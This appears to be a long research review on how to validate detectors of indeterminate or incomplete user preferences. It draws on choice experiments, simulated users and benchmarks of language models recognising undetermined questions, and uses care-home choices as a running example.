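The two kinds of pairs gave clearly different results. Among people who at first ranked neither career higher, 79% still ranked neither higher after the extra holidays. Only 10% did so for the law firms, and most of the others took the job with the holidays. The dollar left 60% undecided between friends and sport, but it settled the choice for 77% of those who had ranked neither gym higher. Missing facts are less likely to explain the indecision here than in the gambles, because most people know what an evening with friends is like, even if they may be unsure how an artist's life would turn out.

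These percentages exclude everyone who had a preference from the start, which was most people for the hard pairs. In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) tried to avoid this by asking participants to name two countries they could not rank as places to live, for one year or for 25 years. They then added a dollar a week to one of the two. The table shows participants' progress through the questions in both papers.

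| Choice | People asked | Ranked neither higher | Still neither after the improvement | Also preferred the improved option to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | 99 | 42 | 33 | 20 |
| Friends or sport | 105 | 41 | about 24 | about 17 |
| Two countries for a year | 83 | all, by design | 39 | 13 |
| Two countries for 25 years | 78 | all, by design | 42 | 22 |
| Two law firms | 97 | 92 | 9 | 1 |
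| Two gyms | 104 | not reported | about 20 | 4 |

Only people in the last column gave all the answers that the small-improvement argument requires. They are 16% to 28% of those asked about the hard pairs and 1% to 4% of those asked about the easy ones, so people who look undecided are more common with hard pairs but still a minority. If an evaluator labelled all 99 people in the first row "indeterminate", a detector that picked out exactly the 20 who gave all the required answers would have a sensitivity of 20%. Asking people to name their own hard pair barely increased the share who gave all these answers.

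The last column is needed because someone who doesn't value the improvement, such as a better bus connection, may not switch to A+ even if they were indifferent. But people's answers about whether A+ is better than A depend on what they were asked before. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 people only whether a drink, event or course was better with a 5% discount than without, between 85% and 91% said yes for each. Among people who had just answered "neither" twice, only 6 of 21 said yes for drinks, 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses.

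Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into broad clumps of value and keep ignoring improvements too small to move an option into another clump. In the earlier paper, they also mention that some participants may have stopped paying attention. In either case, an evaluator who asks the three questions in a row may partly be measuring a habit of answering "neither".

Even the 20 people in the first row may not all lack a ranking in the strict sense, because, as Espinoza argues, their answers fit vagueness just as well. Messerli and Reuter also meant to ask about the participants' own preferences, but their question was which career was "better". Someone who firmly wanted to be an artist could still reply that neither career is better in general.

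### Wider trade-offs

A pair that is hard for one person may be easy for another, so it makes sense to fit the pairs to the person. Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk (2010), in *Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel*, describe a way to do this with engineering students looking for flats. Each flat has a rent and a distance from the places the student cares about. A first round of choices traces three curves for each student, and the student finds all the flats on a given curve equally good. The second round draws its pairs from those curves, so the experimenters can widen the trade-off, offering a much cheaper flat against a much closer one, without making either flat better overall. Half the students are also allowed to answer that the two flats are incomparable. The experimenters predict that these students will give that answer more often as the trade-off widens along one curve,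 and less often when the flats come from curves that are further apart.

The weak point is the first round, in which students could choose a flat or call the two equal but could not decline to compare them. A student who already could not compare some flats still had to give one of those answers, and the curves are based on the assumption that this answer is exact.

Still, a graded test has an advantage over one with two groups, because it only requires some pairs to be more likely than others to be indeterminate. Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues (2012), in *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences*, found such a gradient. Participants who could answer "incomparable" did so more often when each option had a large advantage over the other. Participants who could only state a preference or indifference answered "indifferent" more often for these pairs. So if people weren't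 offered "incomparable" as an answer, the pairs they marked "indifferent" can't safely be used as examples of determinate preferences.

The set-of-weights model explains why width should matter. Homes A and B differ by 3 points on nearness and 4 on staffing. In a milder pair, the differences are a tenth as large, with one home scoring 6.5 and 6.0 and the other 6.2 and 6.4. The cut-off is still 4/7, so a user with weights from 0.4 to 0.7 ranks neither pair. But raising both of the first home's scores by anything over 0.12 makes the user prefer it at every weight, whereas the original pair requires a raise of more than 1.2. The user may therefore call the mild pair a tie, which is very nearly right. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants answered in a similar way. The gambles they ranked equal to the even reference gamble were on average $4.70 from it, measured as a straight line on a graph of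 the two payoffs, while the ones they flagged were $6.30 away. For the lopsided reference gamble, the distances were $6.00 and $9.20.

A detector could exploit this by measuring only how different two options are and ignoring the person. The evaluator can catch it by adding a pair whose options are just as far apart but where one is clearly better. On the same graph-paper measure, homes A and B are 5 points apart. Home E, with scores of 4 and 1, is also 5 points from A, but it is worse than A on both counts. If a detector flags A and E as readily as A and B, it is measuring distance.

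### Extra holidays and tossed coins

Messerli and Reuter also asked 155 people to compare careers in law and architecture. The 71 who ranked neither higher then stated how many extra days of holiday, from 0 to 21, one of the professions would have to offer before they chose it. Messerli and Reuter predicted that people who care more about holidays would need fewer extra days if the careers were strictly incomparable, but not if they were roughly comparable. The average answer was 9 days. The correlation between people's answers and how important they rated holidays was −0.07, and Messerli and Reuter conclude that the two careers were roughly comparable.

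The test does not support that conclusion. Participants could only answer with a number of days up to 21, so anyone for whom no number would be enough had no way to say so, and that is the response strict incomparability most directly predicts. The prediction for rough comparability also seems wrong. Suppose home A needs to gain 1.2 points before the user prefers it, and it offers extra visiting hours. A user who values each hour at 0.1 points needs more than 12 hours, while one who values each at 0.3 needs more than 4. People who care more about the improvement should need less of it under both rough comparability and strict incomparability, so the missing correlation is not evidence for either. With 71 people, a correlation of −0.07 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.17.

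On average, people wanted 11.4 extra days to choose law and 7.0 to choose architecture, but an indifferent person should have settled for one. Each participant answered for only one profession, so the group could be a mixture of people with a hidden preference for law and people with a hidden preference for architecture. A better version would ask everyone for both numbers. Two clearly positive numbers from the same person would be decent evidence of indeterminacy, unless the person was just bargaining. For example, a user with an exact weight of 0.65 already prefers home A by 0.55 points, so they would choose A without any improvement and B only if it improved by more than 0.55. A user with weights from 0.4 to 0.7 would need an improvement of more than 1.2 points to choose A and more than 0.9 to choose B.

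Willingness to toss a coin might also separate indifference from indeterminacy. The philosopher Peter Schaber has claimed that people will happily toss a coin between equal options but find it inappropriate in a hard case. Reuter and Messerli asked 146 people to name two drinks, events or courses they could not rank, offered a 5% discount on one, and asked whether a coin would be an appropriate way to choose. Across the three kinds of choice, 53 of the 82 people who were swayed by the discount (65%) accepted the coin, as did 37 of the 64 who were not (58%). The difference was not significant for any of the three kinds, so the study gives no evidence that refusing a coin indicates a hard choice. However, the samples are too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points, and the second group probably included people who were indifferent but thought 5% too little to bother with.

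People were less willing to let a coin decide when the stakes were higher. Of those choosing a country for one year, 75% accepted a coin toss, compared with 50% of those choosing for 25 years. A detector that treated reluctance to toss a coin as a sign of indeterminacy would therefore tend to flag important decisions, such as choosing a care home for a parent, even when the user has a preference. The survey can't refute Ruth Chang's view that a coin should not settle hard choices, because her claim is about what people ought to do and the survey measured what they find acceptable.

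### Ordinary pairs are less extreme

Testing a detector on built pairs doesn't measure how well it works on the choices an assistant ordinarily faces, even if every label is correct. Evaluators tend to build pairs that are clearly comparable or clearly incomparable, because they can defend those labels, but most ordinary choices fall in between.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of glaring cases of indeterminacy but only 50% of mild ones, and wrongly flags 1% of obviously settled choices but 15% of close ones. If an evaluator tests it on 100 glaring cases and 900 obvious ones, it will make 95 correct flags and 9 false ones, a precision of 91%. Suppose the assistant then handles 1,000 ordinary choices. Of the 100 that are indeterminate, 20 are glaring and 80 are mild, and of the 900 that are settled, 300 are obvious and 600 are close. The same detector now makes 59 correct flags and 93 false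 ones. Its precision drops to 39%, even though 10% of the choices are indeterminate in both sets.

How common indeterminate preferences are in ordinary life also depends on the question. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. They didn't hide facts or garble numbers, and 26% of people answered "Don't know" at least once. Burone and Decancq leave open whether these people lacked a preference, found the trade-off unfamiliar or had not finished making up their minds. Choosing a care home is probably more like comparing lives than like betting on the word of the day, so neither the 3% from the gambles nor the 36% from the hidden payoffs is a sensible guess at how often an assistant will need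 to defer.

### Reading a pass

An evaluator can use built pairs to reliably measure how often a detector raises false alarms on clear cases. When an option is paired with itself, the correct label is "comparable", and this hardly depends on any theory of preference. A detector that often flags such pairs as indeterminate is broken, even if it does well on other tests. If it flags none of 300 such pairs, drawn from different users and different kinds of choice, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than about 1% of pairs like them.

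To test the positives, the evaluator can check whether flags become more common where indeterminacy is more likely. The evaluator can start with a home that is worse than A in both respects, improve its staffing until it resembles B, then improve its nearness until it beats A on both, comparing each version with A. Flags should be rare at each end of the series and more common in the middle. The evaluator doesn't need to know where the middle begins for any particular user, only that an unranked pair is more likely there than at the ends. A flag rate that stays level or rises throughout the series would count heavily against the detector.

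The expected pattern is weaker evidence, because a detector of close calls would produce it too. A user with an exact weight reaches a near-tie somewhere in the series and could easily hesitate there. The evaluator would have to know the weights to distinguish that user from one who has a range of weights.

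## Simulated people and cases indeterminate by stipulation

An evaluator who can't find out a real user's weights can simulate a user. If the evaluator sets the simulated user's weights to range from 0.4 to 0.7, that user's preference between the two care homes is indeterminate by definition, so the evaluator has a label that is missing for real people. But these labels are true only of the simulated users. The evaluator has to assume that real people without a preference behave enough like the simulated ones for the detector to work on both.

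### A user with two tallies

Flanigan and Si simulate a person with several priorities, each with its own weight. The simulation keeps separate tallies of the weighted reasons for each of two options, rather than adding the priorities into one score. If the sum of the two tallies falls below a threshold, the person has little reason to prefer either option and is indifferent. If the sum is large but the tallies are nearly equal, the person is in conflict.

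For the care homes, with the scores divided by ten and a weight of 0.55 on nearness, the tallies are

case for A: 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165

case for B: 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.180

The total is 0.345 and the difference is 0.015. In one of Flanigan and Si's settings, a user is indifferent if the total is under 0.25 and in conflict if the difference is under a quarter of the total (here 0.086), so this user is in conflict. If the homes differed by a tenth as much, the total would be 0.0345 and the user would be indifferent.

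But this user has an exact weight. In the set-of-weights model, someone with a weight of exactly 0.55 slightly prefers B, so the label would be "settled". Both labels are true by stipulation, and no detector can match both.

Indifference here also doesn't require an exact tie. The slightly improved home A+ beats A by 0.2 on each score, so the case for A+ over A is 0.02 and the case for A over A+ is zero. Their total is far below 0.25, so the simulated user counts as indifferent between A+ and A. A detector based on the small-improvement argument works only if the user prefers A+ to A, so it would miss this user's conflict.

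### Forcing the simulated user to choose

Flanigan and Si first tested what happens when such people have to choose. They created 40 random sets of weights and had a learning program, which assumed the usual Bradley-Terry model, estimate each set from choices between candidates with five features. When the simulated people were in conflict or indifferent, they tossed a fair coin, went by their most important decisive priority (the lexicographic rule), or favoured the candidate most like themselves.

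| How the person resolved indecision | Effect on the learned weights | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | errors in no particular direction | 0.5% | 21% |
| Lexicographic rule | top priority overweighted by 0.13 | 1.1% | 17% |
| Bias towards similar candidates | shifted towards the person's own features | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the utility at stake when the program chooses with its learned weights. They are small on average, so a developer who checked only typical decisions might not notice that the weights were wrong. The weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

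The coin tossers will sometimes contradict themselves, which a detector can pick up. The other two groups resolve every conflict by a fixed rule. A user who chooses the nearer home whenever they are torn will pick home A every time, and their record will look like that of someone who firmly prefers A.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used these reports got its error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A program learning from forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people's answers fit its assumptions exactly. A third program, which discarded the undecided answers, had an error of 0.34. Having people distinguish conflict from indifference, instead of just saying they were undecided, made almost no difference.

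The care home example shows why the reports help. Leaving noise aside, the program can infer from a forced choice of B only that the weight on nearness is below 0.57. With thresholds of 0.25, it can infer from a report of conflict that the weight is between 0.44 and 0.69, a much narrower range.

These gains depend on the assumption that people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might say they are undecided too often, to avoid the effort of deciding. Forced choices worked better when the thresholds were so high that the simulated people were undecided about almost everything.

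### Why people toss the coin

Real people also say they are undecided for reasons that this simulation leaves out. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, weekly drinks and number of young dependents. In a pilot study, 60 people had to choose, and the more popular patient got 83% of their votes. Another 62 people could also answer "flip a coin". In their answers, the more popular patient's share was 89% if the coin flips are dropped and 77% if each is split between the two patients, so neither method reproduces the forced choices.

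McElfresh and colleagues then fitted several models to each person's answers in a larger survey. Five were models of indecision, each with a different condition for tossing the coin.

| The person is undecided when | Best fit, coin allowed (106 people) | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| the options are nearly equal in value | 29 | 26 |
| the options are very unequal in value | 11 | 31 |
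| both options are poor | 8 | 1 |
| both options are good | 22 | 1 |
| neither option is better in every respect | 0 | 2 |

For each of the remaining people, the best fit was a neural network, an ordinary choice model or random answering. All five indecision models assume that the person has a utility function, so even an undecided person has a complete underlying ranking. Only the last model resembles incomparability, and it was the best fit for nobody when the coin was allowed. That is weak evidence against incomplete preferences, because this model permits no trade-offs, as if the weight on nearness could be anything from 0 to 1. The study did not fit a model with a narrower range, such as 0.4 to 0.7.

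In the fourth row, "Both options are good" was the best model for 22 people who could toss a coin but for only one who had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may use this rule only when a coin is on offer, or that the paper's assumptions about forced choices may be wrong. In either case, a simulated user fitted to survey data that allowed a coin toss may predict forced choices poorly.

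In one of their examples, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four, so there is no trade-off. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to toss a coin when they could. They may have thought a coin toss was fairer than judging someone by one drink. A simulation that treats every coin toss as a sign of conflict between priorities would mislabel these people.

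### Indeterminate on paper

Two benchmarks from 2026 put the stipulation in a text and test whether a language model notices that the text leaves a question open. Hosseini and colleagues wrote rankings and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the rankings. Suppose a user ranks a garden first, a private bathroom second, a gym third and a library fourth. A home with the garden and the bathroom is better than one with the gym and the library, because each feature of the first home can be paired with a lower-ranked feature of the second. The ranking doesn't determine whether a home with the garden and the library is better than one with the bathroom and the gym.

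Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Given strict, complete rankings of 50 items, the models correctly answered every question about bundles whose answer the rankings determined, but they recognised at most 17% of the undetermined questions as undetermined.

Another task gave the models 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked about a single pair. A long chain of comparisons connected the two items in the determined cases, and no chain connected them in the undetermined cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the question was open and then when it listed "not enough information" as an option.

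| Model | Undetermined, open | Determined, open | Undetermined, with option | Determined, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 17 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 23 | 100 | 10 |

GPT-5.2 gave up its search too early and declared most of the connected pairs incomparable, so its excellent score on the undetermined pairs is misleading on its own. Listing the option made all four models perfect on the undetermined pairs, but it also led Claude to choose that option on pairs it had previously got right. A detector's score on stipulated cases therefore means little without its score on matched settled cases.

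Li and colleagues build this matching into their benchmark, which covers allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. They scored four models on 4,320 of its tasks, using labels from an exact solver. In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the rule selects the apartment whose worst rank from any resident is best. If the text omits how one resident orders apartments 1 and 3, apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should act. If it omits how that resident orders apartments 1 and 2, the winner depends on the missing information, so the model should ask.

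On the tasks with a hidden preference, GPT-6 Astra asked in 704 of the 720 cases that required a question and acted in 671 of the 720 that did not. It got both halves of a pair right 92% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 81% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79% for GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of 540 pairs covering preferences, objectives and constraints, Astra's success rate rose from 77% to 98% when the prompt specified the form of the answer.

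In both benchmarks, the indeterminacy is a logical property of the text. Hosseini and colleagues generate their comparisons from a hidden complete order and show the model only some of them. Li and colleagues' solver assumes that the resident ranks one apartment above the other. The people in these tasks have settled preferences that the text doesn't reveal, just as a user who never mentions their weight still has an exact one.

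A good score on these benchmarks shows that a model can detect when the text it has been given is not enough to determine the answer. An assistant needs that skill, and a clarifying question is often the right response. But everyone in the benchmarks would have an answer if asked, so the benchmarks can't show whether a model would identify someone who wouldn't.

### When the simulation contains its own answer

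Suppose an evaluator simulates users with ranges of weights and tests Wang's design, which flags a case when its reward models disagree. If the reward models cover the same ranges as the simulated users, the detector will be almost perfectly accurate. This result checks the program's arithmetic, but it can't show that real people have ranges of weights, because the evaluator put the ranges into both the users and the detector.

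The gains from reported indecision in Flanigan and Si's study are partly circular, since the learning program was built on the same model of conflict that generated the answers. Flanigan and Si also tested programs that matched that model less closely. A program that had to learn the thresholds did almost as well as one that was given them, and so did a program with weaker assumptions about the noise. But the simulated people still became undecided by the rule built into the program.

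Their forced-choice experiment is a better model for validation because the simulated people violated the program's assumptions. An evaluator can test a detector the same way, by simulating different kinds of choosers who violate its assumptions, including some who have complete preferences but look undecided.

### Rivals with complete preferences

Such rivals are easy to find. The simulated users in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) have exact weights, but they call two options equal with probability

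P(indifferent) = e^(−gap)

where the gap is the difference in utility. They also give a wrong answer 10% of the time. On the care home scores, a user with a weight of 0.55 prefers B by 0.15, so before any such mistakes they would call the homes equal 86% of the time. A detector that treated every refusal to choose as indeterminacy would nearly always flag this user, wrongly.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) describes choosers whose preferences are incomplete to varying degrees. A type 3 chooser can tell two options apart only if they are at least three places apart in an underlying ranking. When offered the whole list, this chooser picks at random from the top three. An evaluator could increase the type one step at a time and check that the detector flags indeterminacy more often.

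Forced choices make the rival explanations hard to separate, because incomplete preferences can then look like irrationality, as Benavoli and colleagues proved. Suppose one user draws a weight at random between 0.4 and 0.7 for each choice, while another has an exact weight of 0.53 but makes errors at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Both pick home A over B 43% of the time.

The table shows the results of testing two simple detectors on these users and three others. The first offers A and B five times and flags anyone who changes their answer. The second also offers A and the plainly worse home D five times, and cancels the flag if the user ever picks D.

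| Simulated user | Correct label | Flagged by first detector | Flagged by second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.4 to 0.7, one drawn at random each time | indeterminate | 92% | 92% |
| Weights 0.4 to 0.7, conflict resolved by nearness | indeterminate | 0% | 0% |
| Weight 0.53, Bradley-Terry errors | settled | 92% | 35% |
| Weight 0.53, errors only between A and B | settled | 92% | 92% |
| Weight 0.65, no errors | settled | 0% | 0% |

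If the evaluator had simulated only the first and last users, the first detector would have seemed excellent, with 92% sensitivity and no false alarms. The results for the third user show that this detector can't distinguish indeterminacy from noise. The second detector does better on that user, but only because the Bradley-Terry model makes the user pick the plainly worse home 18% of the time. A real person choosing between care homes would probably do so far less often.

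The evaluator can measure how often real people make that mistake and give the rival the same error rate. If that rate were 2%, the second detector would wrongly flag the noisy user 84% of the time.

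## Choice patterns that complete preferences cannot produce

A simulation tests a detector only against the rival explanations that the evaluator thought to simulate. Economists can rule out many rivals at once. They describe a broad class of complete preferences, work out every combination of answers that someone in the class could give, and look for people whose answers match none of those combinations. Those people can't have preferences in that class. We can call this identification by exclusion.

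A single choice between the two care homes cannot rule out complete preferences because, as Danan pointed out, someone with complete preferences could have made it too. The evaluator needs questions whose answers constrain each other, like the three comparisons in the small-improvement argument.

The evaluator can label a choice "indeterminate" when complete preferences could not have produced the user's answers, but must leave other choices unlabeled, because people without a preference may happen to answer like people with one. Suppose the test rules out complete preferences for 60 of 1,000 choices, and a detector flags 48 of those 60 and 150 of the other 940. The detector's sensitivity is 80% on the cases that the test can confirm. Its precision could be anything from 24% (48 of 198) to 100%, because any number of the 150 may be indeterminate cases that the test missed.

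### Bets on which shape is larger

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports what is probably the most careful test of this kind. In it, 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto completed 12 rounds online. Each round showed two shapes, and a correct bet on which was larger could win 30 Canadian dollars. L denotes the bet on the left shape and R the bet on the right.

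Participants answered three questions about each pair of shapes. Two asked them to compare each bet, L and then R, with lotteries that had a known chance of winning the same prize, from 0% to 100%. The chance at which someone switches from the bet to the lottery is their probability equivalent for the bet. For example, a person who thought the left shape had a 60% chance of being larger would switch from L to the lottery at 60%. Participants could give a single number or use two sliders to set a range. The third question asked them to choose between L and R, or to let chance decide by filling an urn with 100 balls, some for each bet.

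The ranges that participants reported affected what they received. If one of the lottery questions counted for payment, the computer drew a lottery at random. Participants got the lottery if its chance of winning was above their range and the bet if it was below. If the chance was within their range, a fair coin toss decided between the two. Someone who reported 45% to 55% was therefore asking for a coin toss whenever the lottery's chance of winning was between those figures.

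Someone with exact beliefs should give two single numbers that add up to 100%, and has a reason to mix the balls only if both numbers are 50%. But giving a range or mixing the balls does not by itself show that preferences are incomplete, because many people dislike unknown odds. A cautious person may like an even mixture of L and R because it wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Economists call preferences that favour such mixtures convex, and convex preferences can be complete.

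### Two ranges from 45% to 55%

Suppose a participant reports a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. Halevy and colleagues prove that nobody with complete and convex preferences would do this. They assume completeness and three other things about preferences:

- A higher known chance of winning is better than a lower one.
- If two options are each at least as good as a third, then so is any chance mixture of the two (convexity).
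- If one option is at least as good as another, it stays at least as good when its chance of winning goes up whichever shape is larger, or when the other option's chance goes down in the same way. This is a weak form of transitivity.

They also assume that people answer each question on its own. The argument then takes five steps.

1. The range for L includes 55%, so the participant chose a coin toss between L and a 55% lottery over the lottery itself. If their preferences are complete, the toss must be at least as good to them as the lottery.
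2. For the same reason, a toss between R and the 55% lottery is at least as good as the lottery.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of those two tosses is also at least as good as the lottery.
4. The mixture gives the participant the lottery half the time, L a quarter of the time and R a quarter of the time. Exactly one of L and R wins, so the chance of winning is ½ × 55% + ½ × 50% = 52.5%.
5. A 52.5% chance is therefore at least as good as a 55% chance, which contradicts the assumption that a higher chance is better.

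If the participant's preferences are incomplete, the first step of the argument fails. They may have asked for the toss because they couldn't rank the bet against the lottery, in which case their request doesn't imply that the toss is at least as good.

For other ranges, let u(L) and u(R) be the upper ends. Complete and convex preferences require

½ × [(u(L) + u(R)) / 2 + ½] ≥ the smaller of u(L) and u(R).

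The proof requires the weak form of transitivity only when the upper ends differ. In Halevy and colleagues' example, the participant also mixes the two bets evenly, but the proof does not use this, and a cautious person with complete preferences might do the same.

The table applies the inequality to people who follow Bewley's theory of imprecise beliefs. Someone who thinks the right shape has between a 40% and 70% chance of being larger should report that range for R and 30% to 60% for L.

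| Belief that the right shape is larger | Range for R | Range for L | Left side of the inequality | Smaller upper end | Complete, convex preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | possible |
| 45% to 55% | 45% to 55% | 45% to 55% | 52.5% | 55% | ruled out |
| 40% to 70% | 40% to 70% | 30% to 60% | 57.5% | 60% | ruled out |
| 45% to 70% | 45% to 70% | 30% to 55% | 56.25% | 55% | possible |

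The person in the last row can't rank the two bets, but the test doesn't detect this. Halevy and colleagues also test a narrower class, which includes the best-known theories of caution about unknown odds. This class adds the assumption that replacing one known lottery with another inside a mixture never reverses a ranking. The upper ends can then add up to no more than 100%, which rules out the last row too. Testing the narrower class detects more people who can't rank the bets, but a sceptic could reject the added assumption.

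### What the participants did

Participants gave two single numbers in 59% of rounds and at least one range in the other 41%. The ranges were about 27 percentage points wide on average. In 53% of all rounds, the answers fitted the textbook theory of exact beliefs. Complete and convex preferences could not explain the answers in 43% of the rounds with a range, or about a sixth of all rounds. The narrower class could not explain the answers in 90% of the rounds with a range. Of the 218 participants, 73% gave answers that complete and convex preferences could not explain in at least one round, and 42% did so in three or more.

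These results also show that mixing would be a poor sign of indeterminate preferences. Participants mixed L and R in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those, they had put both bets at exactly 50%, which looks like indifference. Convex preferences could explain another 38%, and only the remaining 30% fell outside the class.

One comparison within the experiment is especially useful for validation. Each participant saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Comparing squares takes only one side of each, while comparing rectangles takes two. Participants picked the larger shape about equally often, in 58% of rounds with the squares and 55% with the rectangles. But they put both bets at 50% half the time for the squares and only 18% of the time for the rectangles. The share of answers outside the convex class was 19% for the squares and 28% for the rectangles. A measure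 of how close the two shapes were in size would have been about the same for both pairs.

Confusion explains some of the violations but probably not most of them. Three of the 12 rounds had an obvious correct answer. Among the 114 people who got all three right, 62% gave answers outside the convex class in at least one of the other nine rounds. The figure was 63% among the 90 people who answered at least four of the five quiz questions correctly on the first attempt. Participants also spent longer on the sliders in rounds where their answers broke the rules, a median of 39.6 seconds compared with 34.6 in other rounds, so they were not simply rushing.

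People who gave a range might have enjoyed the coin toss for its own sake. Halevy and colleagues reply that someone who gives a single number has turned down a toss that would have cost them almost nothing. The toss can't be worth much to that person, so it can't explain a wide range they give in another round. This argument is convincing if a toss is worth the same in every round, but less so if people like tossing coins more when a question is hard.

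A more serious problem is that most of the violations come from a rule other than the inequality. Complete and convex preferences also limit how the urn can relate to the ranges. Someone who puts all 100 balls on R must report a range for R that starts at 50% or higher, and someone who puts 75 or fewer on R must report one that starts at 50% or lower. Of the rounds with a range, 29% broke this rule and 18% broke the inequality, including about 4% that broke both.

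Halevy and colleagues suggest that a version of Bewley's theory, in which people mix the bets when they cannot rank them, may describe their participants better. But people who followed that theory would never break the rule about the urn, so it explains about two thirds of the violations no better than complete preferences do. Some of the participants who broke this rule may have been unable to rank the bets and just picked one, while others may have set a slider carelessly. The rounds that broke the inequality, about 7% of all rounds, are the safest to use as positives.

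### Paying for a coin toss

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had participants make 21 choices between an urn with a known mixture of red and black balls and a sealed urn with an unknown mixture. Across the choices, the known urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their own colour. They could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked the urn for them.

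Someone who values the sealed urn at one exact figure can be indifferent at no more than one of the 21 steps. About half the participants gave the indifferent answer more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the sealed urn with a certain payment, hardly anyone gave that answer more than once, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

A person with complete preferences could still choose the random device at several steps if they like mixtures. According to Halevy and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl addressed this in the version they published in 2019 by measuring how much people would pay for the device. A person with complete preferences can be exactly indifferent between the urns at only one step. If they choose the device at other steps, they must like it better than either urn, so they should pay at least a little for it. Someone who chooses it because they can't rank the urns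 has no such reason to pay. Cettolin and Riedl therefore treat a willingness to pay of zero as a sign of incomplete preferences.

The premise may be wrong in two ways. Some people may like the toss a little but refuse on principle to pay for one, and the test would wrongly label them indeterminate. Others may have no preference and still pay. For example, a user who dreads choosing between two care homes might pay somebody else to decide.

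### Homes that a user accepts together

People can also reveal a gap in their preferences through the options they accept from different menus. In *Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) consider a chooser who accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats. If A and B are tied, whatever beats one also beats the other, so this chooser always accepts both or neither. Our user, with weights from 0.4 to 0.7, would accept either home if offered only A and B. If offered A, B and A+, they would accept B and A+ but reject A, because A+ beats A at every weight. The user accepted both A and B from the first menu but accepted B without A from the second, so A and B were not tied. This repeats the small-improvement argument, but the user only has to say which homes they would accept.

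The rule works only if every unranked pair has a third option that the chooser ranks against one of the two but not the other. Without such an option, the unranked pair looks like a tie. Of the 75,541 incomplete rankings of six options that contain a tie, 80% meet this condition.

But the rule can't confirm that two options are tied. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, points out that such a chooser would make exactly the same choices if every tied pair were instead incomparable. For example, the user might always accept two identical rooms in home A together, and do the same with two homes they cannot compare.

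Another of Gerasimou's rules avoids this problem. Under it, people accept an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer the choice. They accept tied options together, but never accept either of two unranked options while the other is available. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), this rule fitted most of the people who deferred better than utility maximization did. The rule assumes that people defer only because no option is best, so a user who defers because they want to phone their sister first would look undecided even if they already prefer B.

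In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) compared these two kinds of chooser with ordinary utility maximizers. The 282 participants saw 50 menus, each with two to four bundles of gift cards worth £20, and could accept as many bundles as they liked. Half of them could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenter picked one menu at random and the participant took home a bundle from it. They also kept £2.40 if they stuck with a bundle they had accepted, £2.10 if they had deferred, and £1.20 if they switched to one they had rejected. Participants who had accepted the whole menu kept the £2.40 but got a random bundle from it.

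For each participant, Gerasimou searched for the model and the ranking that came closest to their 50 decisions. Accepting only one of two equally good bundles counted as half a mistake. Together, the three models explained about 55% of participants well, with utility maximization the best explanation for 33% and incomplete preferences for 22%. The figures in an earlier draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), were 35% and 21%.

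The 22% are weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than choices that ruled out complete ones would be. Gerasimou allows for mistakes, so a person whose choices come closest to an incomplete ranking may also be fairly close to a complete one. There are 4,683 complete rankings of six options, counting those with ties, and many times more incomplete ones, so an incomplete ranking may fit someone's mistakes by chance. The payment rule also does not penalize participants for accepting an inferior bundle as long as they leave at least one bundle out, so some may have accepted two bundles together despite preferring one of them.

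Complete preferences can also look like a good account of most people's choices when no other kind of model is tested. When Gerasimou considered only complete preferences, and only the 138 people who had to choose, utility maximization left no more than 15 decisions unexplained for 72% of them. For each of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random, it left at least 25 unexplained.

Assistants usually see only what a user booked, not everything the user would have accepted. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) proposes tests for cases where the analyst may see only some of the options a person would choose from each menu.

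### A check that indifference also passes

Nielsen and Rigotti checked whether the flags in their experiment on gambles obeyed a similar rule. If a user flags A against B, they may prefer the better home A+ to B, or flag that pair too, but they should not prefer B to A+. If they did, they would also prefer B to A, and the original pair would not have been unranked. Similarly, they should not prefer a worse version of A to B.

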